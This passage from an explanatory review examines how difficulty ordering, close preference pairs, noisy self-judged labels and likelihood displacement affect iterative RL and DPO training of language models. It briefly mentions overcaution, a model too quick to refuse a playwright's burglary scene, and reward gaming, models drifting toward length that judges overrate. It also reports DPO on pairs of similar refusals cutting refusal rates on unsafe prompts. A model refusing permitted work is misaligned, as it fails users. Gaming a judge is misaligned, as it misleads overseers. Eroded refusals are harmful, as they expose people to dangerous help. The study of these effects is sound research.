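A value of 1 means practice on level $j$ helps level $i$ as much as practice on level $i$ itself. A value between 0 and 1 means it helps less, and a negative value means it does harm. In Sudoku, training on the hardest puzzles transferred strongly to the easier ones, so a model could stop training on the easier levels and still improve on them. In iGSM and KodCode the transfer was much weaker, so a model that moved on to the hardest level made little further progress on the others.

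This account is plausible, but the ratio can be misleading. The numerator is the same in both directions, so any asymmetry between two levels comes entirely from the lengths of their gradients. If $g_i = (1, 0)$ and $g_j = (1, 3)$, a step on level $j$ helps level $i$ as much as direct practice, while a step on level $i$ helps level $j$ only a tenth as much as direct practice. A level that the model has nearly mastered tends to have a small gradient, so transfer to it can look strong when there is little left to learn.

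The adaptive method remeasures transfer every 25 steps and brings back the earlier levels that benefit least from training on the current one. It beat the best fixed schedule on all three tasks, by 1.2 to 3.8 points. The gain was much larger for Llama-3.2-3B on iGSM, where accuracy rose from 67.3 to 87.5 per cent. This is good evidence that a schedule can matter, but the method works by changing both how much practice each level gets and when.

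### Medium problems and a reversed curriculum

Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly tested the choice of difficulty level in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*. They trained Qwen3-8B with a variant of GRPO on 3,036 programming problems from a single level, using three random seeds. Another model had attempted each problem 32 times, succeeding in 81 to 91 per cent of attempts at easy problems, 41 to 59 per cent at medium ones and 5 to 16 per cent at hard ones.

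Training on easy problems brought the fastest early progress, but Sancaktar and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to simple tasks. Training on medium problems worked as well or better overall, and led to higher scores on the medium and hard parts of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Training on hard problems was slow because a program earned a reward only if it passed every test, and few did. The resulting models were competitive on mathematics but fell behind on code.

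These labels describe difficulty for gpt-oss-120b, which is much larger than Qwen3-8B, the model being trained. Qwen3-8B probably solved far fewer than half of the medium problems at the start of training. The result therefore supports avoiding very easy and very hard problems, but not aiming for any particular success rate.

They then compared whole schedules over 40,000 steps. The usual order moved from easy to medium to hard problems. A reversed schedule started with medium problems and switched to easier ones halfway through. Its rationale was that a model's answers become less varied during reinforcement learning, so the early variety should be used on problems that need exploration. Models trained in the usual order learned faster and did better on easy test problems, but tended to do worse on harder ones. Uniform sampling was also weaker, because easy problems dominated it. The reversed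 schedule gave higher scores on medium problems but only limited gains on hard ones. Scores on both levelled off, and sometimes fell, once training moved to easier problems.

The reversed schedule left out both the hardest and the easiest problems, so it doesn't test order alone. Sancaktar and colleagues acknowledge that training on medium problems throughout might do just as well. Another schedule ran from hard to medium to easy and gave each level almost as much time as the usual order did. Models learned more slowly on it than on the medium-first version, and results varied much more between seeds because early progress depended on a few lucky successes.

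*A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) reports that, across three seeds, GRPO did better when training progressed from medium problems to moderately harder ones than when it stayed at medium, but a further increase in difficulty consistently lowered performance. The comparison changes the set of problems as well as their order.

The variety of training problems may matter more than their order. Sancaktar and colleagues found that a model trained on 20,000 problems spread across four kinds of programming task did better on mathematics, which it had not trained on, than a model trained on 20,000 problems of one kind.

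### Two stages of self-judged puzzles

The clearest reported gain from order comes from an experiment close to iterative preference training. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-4B write eight answers to each knights-and-knaves puzzle and judge each answer 16 times. They then used DPO to train it on pairs of answers, one that it had mostly judged correct and one that it had mostly judged wrong. Accuracy on test puzzles with two to eight people rose from 31.0 per cent to 41.2 per cent after training on a mixture of puzzles with two to five people, and to 44.8 per cent when training covered puzzles with two or three people before those with four or five.

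Qi and colleagues suggest that easy puzzles give the model more reliable labels early on, when it is a poor judge. On a sample of 100 answers, half of them correct, its judgments were right 55 per cent of the time at first and 72 per cent after one round of training. But label noise cannot be the whole explanation, because the two-stage order still did better, by 53.3 to 48.8 per cent, when they replaced the model's judgments with the true answers.

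A simpler explanation is that the two-stage model had two rounds of training. After the first stage, it wrote new answers and made new pairs from them, whereas the mixture used only pairs from the original model. Other results support this explanation. Two rounds on the easy puzzles alone gave 43.3 per cent, so most of the advantage over the mixture did not require harder puzzles. On test puzzles with six to eight people, two easy rounds scored 20.3 per cent and the easy-to-hard order scored 20.6 per cent. With a self-judged first round and true answers in the second, training on easy puzzles alone reached 53.2 per cent overall, about the same as the best easy-to-hard result. Fresh pairs from an improved model therefore seem to have mattered more than the order of the puzzles.

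The size of the gain also depends on how strictly the developer filters the model's judgments. Easy-to-hard training beat the mixture at three of the four thresholds tested but did about a point worse at the strictest. Ding and Ye found smaller gains when they trained a model on its own answers, with easy-to-hard the best fixed schedule on both tasks by only about a point.

Self-judged training mostly made the models more consistent at solving puzzles they could already solve. Over three rounds on easy puzzles, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 31.0 to 44.1 per cent, but the share of puzzles the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 78.0 to 78.8 per cent. Accuracy on harder puzzles improved, but stayed well below what training with true answers achieved. When trained on open-ended reasoning problems, whose answers are difficult to check, the same model gained only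 1.6 points on MATH500, a mathematics test, and nothing on GSM8K. A larger, 12-billion-parameter model came close to the results of training with true labels (52.8 against 53.6 per cent) when it also revised its answers in response to its own criticism.

### Rehearsing earlier levels

A model that moves from one level to the next can lose its earlier skills. Chen and colleagues measured this by training models on two mathematical skills, either one after the other or mixed together. Mixing gave scores 4.8 points higher, and 76 per cent of the difference came from forgetting the skill taught first. A developer who tests only the most recent skill would miss this loss. To prevent it, the developer can keep some of the earlier material in later training.

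The method that Pant and colleagues tested makes rehearsal depend on the model's results. Its task is Countdown, in which the model must combine two to five given numbers to reach a target. With the levels numbered from 0 to 3, the chance of drawing a puzzle from level $k$ is proportional to

$$e^{-(k-x)^2/2\sigma^2} + 0.01.$$

The centre $x$ moves from the easiest level to the hardest during training, and the spread $\sigma$ determines how much practice the neighbouring levels get. A fixed schedule sets the pace and the spread in advance. The feedback version adjusts both and widens the spread when accuracy on either of the two easiest levels falls below its previous best.

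| Average accuracy (%) | GRPO without a schedule | Fixed schedule | Feedback schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 43.2 | 44.5 | 45.8 |
| Run 2 | 47.0 | 41.9 | 58.9 |
| Run 3 | 7.7 | 19.2 | 25.1 |
| Run 4 | 7.7 | 34.3 | 39.9 |
| Mean | 26.4 | 35.0 | 42.4 |

The feedback schedule beat the fixed one in every run, but more than half of its total advantage comes from the second run. Pant and colleagues do not claim statistical significance, given only four runs and large variation between them. The fixed schedule's advantage over plain GRPO comes entirely from the two runs in which plain GRPO collapsed. In the other two, plain GRPO did slightly better on average.

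The role of rehearsal is uncertain. In the third run, forgetting caused the method to widen $\sigma$ from 0.5 to about 0.63. With the centre midway between the second and third levels, this raises the easiest level's share of practice from about 2 per cent to about 4 per cent. When Pant and colleagues repeated the second run with $\sigma$ fixed at 0.5, accuracy fell from 58.9 to 26.2 per cent. But $\sigma$ had changed only modestly in the original run, so general instability may explain much of the drop.

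Other experiments suggest that order affects the reliability of training more than the best score a model can reach. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) trained a model to write designs for neural networks. A random order matched or beat the curriculum's best score at most steps, but its results varied more during training, and at one point none of its 15 designs worked. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), small models trained less stably with a random order, but the difference was smaller in larger models.

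Rehearsal can also have a drawback. In a further experiment, Sancaktar and colleagues built sets of three related problems. An easy one might ask for the angle between two compass bearings, a medium one for the smallest sector that contains a whole list of bearings, and a hard one for such a sector at every point of a network. Models trained on a schedule that kept more easy problems in later training solved more of these problems, but the improvement did not carry over to the benchmarks. The researchers suggest that updates from easy and hard problems interfere with each other.

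### What this implies for preference pairs

Most of these experiments used tasks with answers a program can check, and all of them scheduled problems rather than rejected answers. When Qi and colleagues moved from easy to harder puzzles, they still paired an answer the model judged correct with one it judged wrong. None of the five main studies tested whether narrowing the quality gap between preferred and rejected answers over time helps. Their harder tests contain more steps or more people, not an adversary looking for weaknesses, so they provide little evidence of how well a refusal would hold up against a new attack.

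Direct evidence on preference pairs is mixed. In Selective DPO, shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, but Li and colleagues found that training from easy to hard clearly beat a random assignment to the same stages. Their result is the strongest evidence against the view that order matters little, and it concerns chat preferences, where judge errors and disagreements about quality are more common than in arithmetic.

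In iterative training, a developer cannot shuffle all the pairs in advance, because the model has not yet written the later ones. The nearest equivalent is to save pairs from earlier rounds and mix them into later rounds. In the phone example, some round-three pairs would still include the advice to charge a wet phone as the rejected answer. This would guard against forgetting. Even a few old pairs could have an effect, because the reset restores each reused pair's initial weight. But their chosen answers also come from earlier rounds, so too many old pairs could pull the model back towards answers it has since improved on.

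Order may matter more when the training data conflict. Chen and colleagues split a set of mathematics problems at random and wrote the answers in each half using a different but correct convention. Training on the halves in turn rather than mixed together hardly changed the model's accuracy, but it strongly affected which convention the model used. In their theory, a model trained on the halves in turn adopts the convention of the last stage, while mixing produces a compromise. Stating the convention in the prompt removed the effect.

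They did not test preference training, but alignment data often contain similar conflicts. One round might reward refusing anything that mentions burglary, while the next rewards helping a playwright with a burglary scene. If the last round has the most influence, the order could determine whether the model ends up too permissive or too quick to refuse, even if it doesn't affect scores on reasoning tests.

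## What a model can learn from two answers of nearly equal quality

Supporters of hard and easy negatives disagree first about what information a close pair contains. In the round-three phone example, one answer recommends moving air and the other recommends a bag of rice. That difference is useful, so the model could learn from it. But the model is trained on the difference only through a label, which may be wrong, and a loss function, which may not use the label as the developer intended. A developer should drop close pairs if they contain too little information, but could keep them and fix the judge or the loss if the fault lies there.

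### How often the label is right

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge picks the better of two answers with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the true difference in their rewards.

| True gap $\Delta$ | Correct labels (%) | Net push towards the better answer | Judgments needed for 88% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 62 | 0.24 | about 22 |
| 0.1 | 52.5 | 0.05 | about 550 |

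In the DPO gradient, every pair has the same weight at the start of a round, so a wrong label pushes the model away from the better answer as hard as a right one pushes it closer. Over many pairs with a gap of $\Delta$, the wrong labels cancel part of the push from the right ones, leaving a net share of $\sigma(\Delta) - (1-\sigma(\Delta)) = 2\sigma(\Delta) - 1$ of the total push. At a gap of 0.1, that share is only a twentieth.

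Close pairs therefore still contain useful information, but recovering it takes many judgments. A developer could find the right label by taking the majority of those judgments, which is how the last column was calculated. This works only if the judge's mistakes are independent, so it would not correct a judge that consistently favors the rice answer.

With only one label per pair, the DPO loss keeps falling as $d$ grows, so the model also learns to be confident about a distinction on which the judge was almost guessing. If the judge compared the same two answers many times, the average loss would be lowest at $d = \Delta$, and a gap of 0.1 would teach the model only a very slight preference.

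### When the model is also the judge

Self-rewarding training can make these mistakes build up. Suppose the model slightly overrates the rice answer because the remedy sounds familiar. As judge, it marks that answer as chosen. DPO then makes the answer more likely, and the model trained on this mistake judges the next round.

The judge's bias also matters more when the answers are closer in quality. If the judge adds 0.5 to the reward of the worse answer, it labels 82 per cent of pairs correctly when the true gap in reward is 2, 50 per cent when the gap is 0.5, and 40 per cent when the gap is 0.1.

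*CREAM*, by a different group from Temporal Self-Rewarding (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024), reports such a decline in a Llama-2 model with about 7 billion parameters. The model wrote five answers to each prompt and ranked them by DPO's implicit reward, because models of this size grade poorly when asked for a score. After two rounds, its average accuracy on five tests of science, common sense and mathematics had fallen from 49.4 to 40.1 per cent. When an external reward model, helped by the answer keys, ranked the answers instead, accuracy rose to 59.4 per cent, so the model could evidently learn from its own answers if they were ranked well.

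In ordinary self-rewarding on Llama-3, the choice of training pairs was close to arbitrary. The versions of the model before and after the first round agreed on the order of two answers only 39 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50. They picked the same best and worst answers for 3 per cent of prompts, when chance would give 5.

CREAM's remedy is to soften the labels. It measures the rate of agreement $C$ between the current model and the previous one, and replaces the DPO loss with

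$$\mathcal{L} = C\log(1+e^{-d}) + (1-C)\log(1+e^{d}).$$

This loss is lowest where $\sigma(d) = C$, so when the agreement rate $C$ is 0.73, it stops pushing the answers apart once $d$ reaches about 1. Under CREAM, Llama-2 finished at 50.5 per cent and Llama-3 at 83.4 per cent. Llama-3 finished at 80.7 per cent with ordinary self-rewarding and 82.1 per cent with the external reward model.

These results are better evidence that the labels were overconfident than that agreement can identify bad ones. *CREAM* averages $C$ over all the prompts in a round, so it softens every label equally, whether or not the pair is close. A constant chosen by hand did almost as well on Llama-2 (50.0 per cent), though not on Llama-3 (81.3 per cent). Two successive models can also agree because they share a bias, or because soft labels changed the model very little. Agreement under CREAM eventually reached 92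 per cent, but its ranking accuracy never rose above about 70 per cent.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compared the verdict a model gives when asked which of two answers is better with the preference implied by its implicit reward. In Mistral-7B, the two disagreed on 48 to 52 per cent of pairs in every round, about the rate expected by chance. Zhou and colleagues added a loss that trains the model to make the two agree, and applied DPO only to pairs on which they did.

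Over three rounds, the length-controlled win rate rose from 10.8 to 14.5, 18.5 and 24.9 per cent. Under ordinary self-rewarding it went from 10.7 to 12.6, 11.4 and 10.7 per cent. Labels that both judges agreed on were also more accurate on RewardBench than those of either judge alone. Removing the agreement filter in the third round still left a win rate of 22.4 per cent, so the filter explains only part of the method's success.

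Training on labels from Skywork, a specialised reward model with strong benchmark results, raised the win rate only to 15.9 per cent, which complicates the case for better labels. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Skywork is less reliable on Mistral's answers because it learned from other models' answers. But their method also relabels pairs at every training step, while the baselines label them once per round, which may account for some of the difference.

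### How both answers can become less likely

Training on a correctly labeled pair can still make the chosen answer less likely. The DPO loss depends on the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, so the loss can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls proportionally more. The lost probability must go to answers outside the pair. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and trace it to pairs whose two answers have similar representations in the model.

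The mechanism is easiest to follow with one-word answers. A language model has a vector for each word, and it gives high probability to words whose vectors match its internal state. Training it to prefer "No" to "Never" moves that state in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction cancels much of what the two words have in common, including their negative meaning, and the remainder may point towards "Yes".

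Suppose the vectors have a single dimension, agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Subtracting "Never" from "No", the preferred answer, gives +1, so training moves the state towards agreement. Moving it by one unit changes the scores of "Never", "No" and "Yes" by −2, −1 and +1. If their probabilities were 10, 85 and 5 per cent, they become 3, 68 and 29 per cent. The odds of "No" against "Never" have risen from 8.5 to 23, so the loss has fallen, but "Yes" has become nearly six times as likely.

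Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in real models trained on a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words that gained probability. Displacement also occurred with words of opposite meaning. Llama-3-8B lost almost all of its probability for "Yes" when trained to prefer it to "No", but much of it went to harmless variants such as a lower-case "yes".

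For longer answers, they derived a score that predicts displacement. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the model's internal states over the words of the chosen and rejected answers. The score is

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2,$$

and a higher value means that the chosen answer is more likely to lose probability. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and the amount of displacement followed the ranking exactly. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict it. What matters is similarity inside the model, which is related to the quality gap but isn't the same thing.

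Their safety experiment resembled iterative training. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each wrote two answers to unsafe prompts, and a judge preferred refusals to non-refusals. Both models already refused most of these requests, so more than 70 per cent of the prompts produced two refusals, which a reward model then ranked. Although the training never rewarded compliance over refusal, DPO on these pairs lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent, and Llama's from 74.4 to 33.4. Refusal rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

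A better judge would probably not have prevented the drop in refusals. Choosing the preferred refusal at random gave similar results, which suggests that the drop came from applying DPO to two similar refusals, whichever was preferred. Pairs of two non-refusals also lowered the refusal rate. Training only on the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised it. Adding a term that directly increases the chosen answer's probability also raised it, but by less. These rates cover only unsafe prompts, so they don't show whether the filtered models also refused more harmless requests.

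This is a particular danger for training in rounds. As a model gets better at refusing the burglary play, more of its sampled pairs will be two refusals. Further training on the best and worst of these refusals could undo the earlier progress.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, give a more general account, in which displacement does not require similar answers. The name refers to a drastic drop in the rejected answer's probability, a degradation of training into mere suppression of that answer, and a dispersion of probability to unseen answers. They compare how sensitive the DPO loss is to the two probabilities:

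$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)} = -\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}.$$

If the chosen answer is 100 times as likely as the rejected one, the loss is 100 times as sensitive to a change in the rejected answer's probability as to an equal change in the chosen answer's. As the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, the pressure to raise the chosen answer's probability fades. Lowering the rejected answer's probability can then lower the chosen answer's too, because the two answers share words and patterns.

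However, the ratio overstates the imbalance, because training adjusts a language model's log-probabilities more directly than its probabilities, and the loss is equally sensitive to the log-probabilities of the two answers. The stronger part of the argument is that nothing in DPO keeps the chosen answer's probability from falling.

Yan and colleagues also trained a small network on four prompts and ten possible answers, with no similarity between the answers built in. The probability of the chosen answers rose at first but eventually fell, while the two answers absent from the training pairs became more likely. The effect was mildest when the chosen and rejected answers both started out fairly likely, as they do when the model writes its own pairs. This is only limited reassurance, because the models in the safety experiment also wrote their own pairs.

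### Imitating the better answer

If DPO handles close pairs badly, a developer can train on them with a different loss. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, from February 2026, tests this on UltraFeedback, measuring the quality gap between two answers by the difference in the dataset's own ratings. Its first experiment applied plain DPO to three subsets of 5,000 pairs. Win rates dropped as the gaps narrowed, and the loss fell more slowly on close pairs.

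The proposed method, MixDPO, trains the model in two stages. It classes a pair as difficult if the two answers' ratings differ by less than 0.5, as they do in 7,387 of about 61,000 pairs. The model first trains with DPO on the other pairs, from the widest rating gap to the narrowest. It then trains on the difficult pairs by imitating only the chosen answers. Imitation directly raises the probability of the chosen answer, so it avoids displacement.

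| Starting model and method | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, before preference training | 3.7 | 10.2 | 3.9 | 4.82 |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 9.4 | 16.8 | 20.4 | 5.94 |
| Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO | 8.9 | 30.4 | 20.5 | 5.82 |
| Llama-3-8B, MixDPO | 14.4 | 36.7 | 16.6 | 6.17 |
| Mistral-7B, before preference training | 2.4 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 4.53 |
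| Mistral-7B, DPO | 5.1 | 4.7 | 10.0 | 5.14 |
| Mistral-7B, Selective DPO | 3.9 | 5.5 | 10.2 | 4.98 |
| Mistral-7B, MixDPO | 7.7 | 6.7 | 10.2 | 5.55 |

MixDPO leads on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, but with Llama it scores nearly 4 points below plain DPO on Arena-Hard. In a more direct test, three copies of Llama went through the same first stage. One copy then stopped, one continued with DPO on the difficult pairs, and one was trained to imitate the chosen answers. Imitation gave the best length-controlled win rate but changed the raw win rate little. Since the second stage also counteracts overlong answers, some of its benefit may come from shorter answers rather than from what the model learns from close pairs.

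A robustness check suggests that DPO on the closest pairs does harm. When the closest tenth of the pairs was swapped with the next closest tenth, so that the model trained on the closest pairs with DPO and imitated the slightly easier ones, the length-controlled win rate fell from 14.4 to 8.7 per cent.

Imitation works only in small amounts here. When the threshold rose from 0.5 to 1, the second stage covered 18,653 pairs and the win rate dropped to 6.5 per cent. At a threshold of 1.5, the second stage covered about half the dataset and the win rate was 3.8 per cent, almost the same as before preference training. Imitating the chosen answers of the whole dataset, without DPO, gave a win rate of 0.3 per cent.

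*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* attributes the harm from close pairs to likelihood displacement, but its other results give this little support. Plain DPO had a win rate of 9.4 per cent. Removing the tenth of pairs selected by CHES score lowered it to 8.1, and adding an imitation term to the DPO loss on every pair lowered it to 4.3. The two answers in closely rated pairs also tended to be further apart according to a separate text-embedding model. Razin and colleagues expect displacement to be mostly harmless in general instruction-following. It looks like a serious risk for safety training, where lost probability can go to harmful answers, but a doubtful explanation for lower chat scores.

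Pan and colleagues question whether the quality gap between the two answers matters much. They used a strong reward model to rank five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and averaged their results over three training runs. When the rejected answer was the worst of the five, improving the chosen answer from fourth best to best raised the length-controlled win rate from 25.8 to 36.5 per cent. When the chosen answer was the best, changing the rejected answer from the worst to the second best lowered the win rate only to 33.6 per cent.

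In another experiment, the chosen answers stayed the same and only the rejected answers changed. Widening the average gap from 1.9 to 3.5 points on the reward model's scale raised the win rate by 1.4 percentage points, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 raised it by 0.8. Improving the chosen answers while holding the gap roughly constant raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 percentage points. Close pairs therefore seem to do little harm when the labels are consistent and the chosen answers are good. But these gaps were not very small. If the scores are Bradley–Terry rewards, an average gap of 1.3 corresponds to labels that are right about 79 per cent of the time.

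How much a model gains from imitation also depends on the answers it imitates. When Pan and colleagues trained a model only to imitate the best of the five answers, its win rate rose from 12.7 to 35.8 per cent, close to the 37.6 per cent it reached with DPO and freshly written negatives. This contrasts with the 0.3 per cent from imitating UltraFeedback's ordinary chosen answers. Better answers are a likely reason, although the models and judges also differed.

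When a model writes both answers, the better one may not be such a good example. Wang and colleagues' study of Temporal Self-Rewarding included a baseline trained to imitate the model's own top-rated answers. Its length-controlled win rate was 9.0 per cent after one round and 6.6 after four, while ordinary self-rewarding with DPO reached 19.9. In this setting, most of the improvement came from the contrast with a worse answer, so losing that contrast is a more serious problem than Pan and colleagues' results suggest.

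### Why narrowing the gap helped in one experiment and hurt in another

Xu and colleagues deliberately narrowed the quality gap between the two answers during training, and their model improved slightly more than with a fixed gap. In self-rewarding training, the gap narrowed without intervention, and Wang and colleagues got better results by widening it again. The two experiments took their labels from different sources.

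In Xu and colleagues' method, the score requested in the prompt decides the label, so the chosen and rejected answers come from different distributions even when their quality is close, and the labels can still consistently favor the same kind of answer. In ordinary self-rewarding, both answers come from the same model and the same prompt, and only the judge separates them. As the quality gap narrows, a weak judge's labels become random. The chosen and rejected answers then have the same distribution, and under Pan and colleagues' formula the model has nothing to learn from them.

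The evidence favours this explanation. Small models that judged themselves ranked answers almost at random in both CREAM and the study by Zhou and colleagues, and Llama-2 went from declining to improving when it received better labels. But it is unclear whether the gap closed equally far in both experiments. Xu and colleagues describe cutting the requested difference from 7 points to 1, which is close to the ninefold shrinkage measured in self-rewarding, although the scores given with their results imply a smaller cut. The real difference in quality may also have narrowed by less than they requested, in which case their model may never have trained on pairs as close as those in self-rewarding.

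Labels are probably not the whole explanation either. Wibisono and colleagues found that easier pairs worked better even when an oracle supplied the true rewards. Another method called *DRIFT*, unrelated to the one that sorts maths problems by difficulty, provides a comparison without a judge. It takes conversations in which a user complained about an answer, uses that answer as the rejected one, and has the model write the chosen answer after seeing the complaint. The baseline produces chosen answers in the same way, but has the current model write the rejected answer without seeing the complaint.

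A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model started at 48.7 on WildBench, a test built from real user requests. After two rounds of training on about 11,000 conversations, it scored 51.7 with the old negatives and 46.2 with the fresh ones. A wide gap in quality seemed to help even though no judge chose the labels. The advantage was less consistent with 4,000 conversations. After the second round, the 14-billion-parameter model had a length-controlled win rate of 47.3 per cent with fresh negatives and 43.5 per cent with old ones. The old negatives also came from ChatGPT, so the model may have learned partly to avoid ChatGPT's style.

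To separate the explanations, a researcher would have to train the same model on pairs with wide gaps and on pairs with narrow gaps, labelling each set both by prompt and by the model's own judgment. Recording the probability of the chosen answers during training would show whether displacement contributes. If narrow gaps were harmful only under self-judgment, a developer could keep close pairs and spend more on labelling them. If they were harmful under both kinds of label, better labelling would not be enough, and the developer would have to change the loss or widen the gap.

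## Whether gains from repeated rounds carry over to other tasks

Better labels or a different loss may allow later rounds to keep improving the model, but researchers usually measure that improvement on prompts similar to the training prompts, using a judge with preferences similar to the training judge's. A higher score on such a test could mean that the model has learned something general, such as checking whether a popular remedy works, or only that it has adapted to that kind of prompt and judge.

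A gain might fail to transfer because the rejected answers have become so similar to the preferred ones that the pairs teach accidental features. The model's answers might also have grown so alike that it no longer produces the approach a new task needs. Or the model might have learned to produce more each round of something the judge overrates, such as length. The first problem calls for wider gaps within pairs, the second for more varied answers, and the third for a better judge. Most experiments let all three causes operate at once, but the most useful ones hold at least one fixed.

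### Training on arithmetic, testing on algebra

*Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, July 2024) was the first systematic study of the problem. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on common-sense questions, grade-school maths (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH) and short programming problems. Every run began with ordinary fine-tuning on the task. In each later round, the model wrote 50 answers per problem, and the researchers marked them against the known solutions. Some models were then fine-tuned on their own correct answers, some were trained with DPO on pairs of correct and wrong answers, and some alternated between the two methods.

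Accuracy generally rose, then levelled off or slipped after four or five rounds. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B scored 61.8 per cent after the initial fine-tuning. It then reached 68.9 with imitation, 71.0 with DPO and 72.8 with alternation, although these figures come from the rounds that scored best on the test. Methods that included DPO usually did best where the model already gave mostly correct answers, and imitation usually did best elsewhere.

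Wu and colleagues tested whether Mistral-7B had learned to solve harder problems. They took the problems it solved in a later round but had failed after the initial fine-tuning, and gave the earlier model up to 64 attempts at each. It solved nearly all of them at least once, so the later rounds had mostly taught the model to choose the right answer from those it could already produce. The test means little for the common-sense questions, which have five options, because 64 random guesses would almost always include the right one. It is more informative for maths, and Qi, Baby and colleagues found a similar result with self-judged logic puzzles.

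This kind of gain can still be valuable for alignment, because a model that recommends moving air for a wet phone every time is much more useful than one that does so once in 64 attempts. But more reliable advice about wet phones is no reason to expect better advice about burns.

To test transfer, Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B in rounds on GSM8K and evaluated it on the algebra problems in MATH, which have five levels of difficulty. Average accuracy on algebra fell over the rounds with imitation and with alternation, but rose with DPO alone. Wu and colleagues summarise their findings as a decline in out-of-distribution generalisation, which does not describe DPO's average.

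They object that DPO's improvement came from the easy problems. Writing $A_1$ and $A_5$ for accuracy on the easiest and hardest levels, they measure the disparity between them as

$$\frac{A_1 - A_5}{A_1}.$$

The disparity widened under all three methods, and the researchers conclude that DPO improved performance on simple problems at the expense of complex ones. A wider disparity alone cannot establish this, because the disparity can grow even when the model improves on both. For example, if accuracy rose from 40 to 60 per cent on the easiest level and from 10 to 12 per cent on the hardest, the disparity would grow from 0.75 to 0.80.

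Hard negatives cannot explain the decline under imitation, which uses no negatives. Exploitation of the judge is also an unlikely cause. An answer key can mark a lucky guess as correct, but it does not favor long or confident answers.

### Answers that grow alike

Wu and colleagues suggest that loss of diversity may be responsible. They sampled 50 answers per problem in each round and measured diversity in wording, in meaning and, for maths, in the equations. All three decreased under every method, among both correct and incorrect answers. A model that solves word problems in only one way may have no alternative when algebra requires one. But under DPO, average accuracy on algebra rose even as diversity fell, so a loss of diversity does not always prevent transfer.

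Some narrowing may be inherent in self-rewarding. Fu and colleagues, who proved that the influence of a poor starting model fades over the rounds, base the proof on the quantity

$$\kappa = \text{the average over prompts of } \frac{1}{\pi(y^*\mid x)},$$

where $y^*$ is the model's most likely answer. If that answer always has a probability of 0.1, $\kappa$ is 10, and if the model never writes anything else, $\kappa$ is 1. Fu and colleagues treat the reduction of $\kappa$ over the rounds as growing stability, but it also means that the model concentrates on fewer answers.

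The mix of training problems can narrow too. A model that imitates its own correct answers gets most of them from problems it finds easy. *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (2025) measured this in models that work with images as well as text. The original data had a balanced range of difficulty, but the easiest of five levels made up 51.1 per cent of the self-generated data, and the hardest was nearly absent. Over the rounds, problems the model always solved took a growing share, while those it solved a quarter of the time dropped out. This could be one reason imitation transferred poorly to algebra. DPO with an answer key partly avoids this narrowing, because a problem the model always solves yields no preference pair.

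*Better, Faster* (2026) found a similar rise and decline when Qwen2.5-1.5B, a newer but much smaller model, was trained for five rounds on its own correct answers to medical questions. The paper suggests that the model overfit to easy examples. With a method that collected more hard examples, performance kept improving through the fifth round, though by less each time.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) applied up to six rounds of DPO to a model that turns another network's internal states into text. Most of the gains came in the first few rounds. The model still gave different outputs for different inputs, but it repeated itself more within each output. The researchers therefore used validation scores to choose which round's model to keep, instead of automatically taking the last.

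### What the judge overrates

Most open-ended requests have no answer key, so the judge's preferences can influence every round. Answers often get longer as a result. In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback prompts and found that its answers became much longer over repeated rounds.

One of their single-round comparisons kept the same judge, a small reward model called PairRM, and changed who wrote the training answers. A model trained on other models' answers wrote 1,623 characters on average, while one trained on its own answers wrote 2,198, so the judge's bias toward length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The self-generated answers in a pair were also much more alike, with an average similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.64 for answers from other models.

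Shen and colleagues suggest that DPO reacts too strongly to such similar pairs. Wang and colleagues proposed the opposite in Temporal Self-Rewarding, that the gradient shrinks, and neither group isolated its mechanism. A simpler explanation is that a judge's bias has more influence on close pairs, so even a slight bias toward longer answers can decide which answer wins.

*AIPO* addresses the problem by changing the loss. Let $s_{\text{ref}}$ be the chosen answer's log-probability under the reference model minus the rejected answer's, which is positive when the reference model gives the chosen answer the higher probability. The new loss replaces $d$ with $d - \alpha\beta s_{\text{ref}}$, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant, and adds a term for imitating the chosen answer. At the start of a round, a pair's weight is then $\sigma(\alpha\beta s_{\text{ref}})$ instead of 0.5, so pairs get more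 weight when the judge and the reference model rank the two answers the same way. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities, so the change also gives more weight to pairs in which the chosen answer is shorter.

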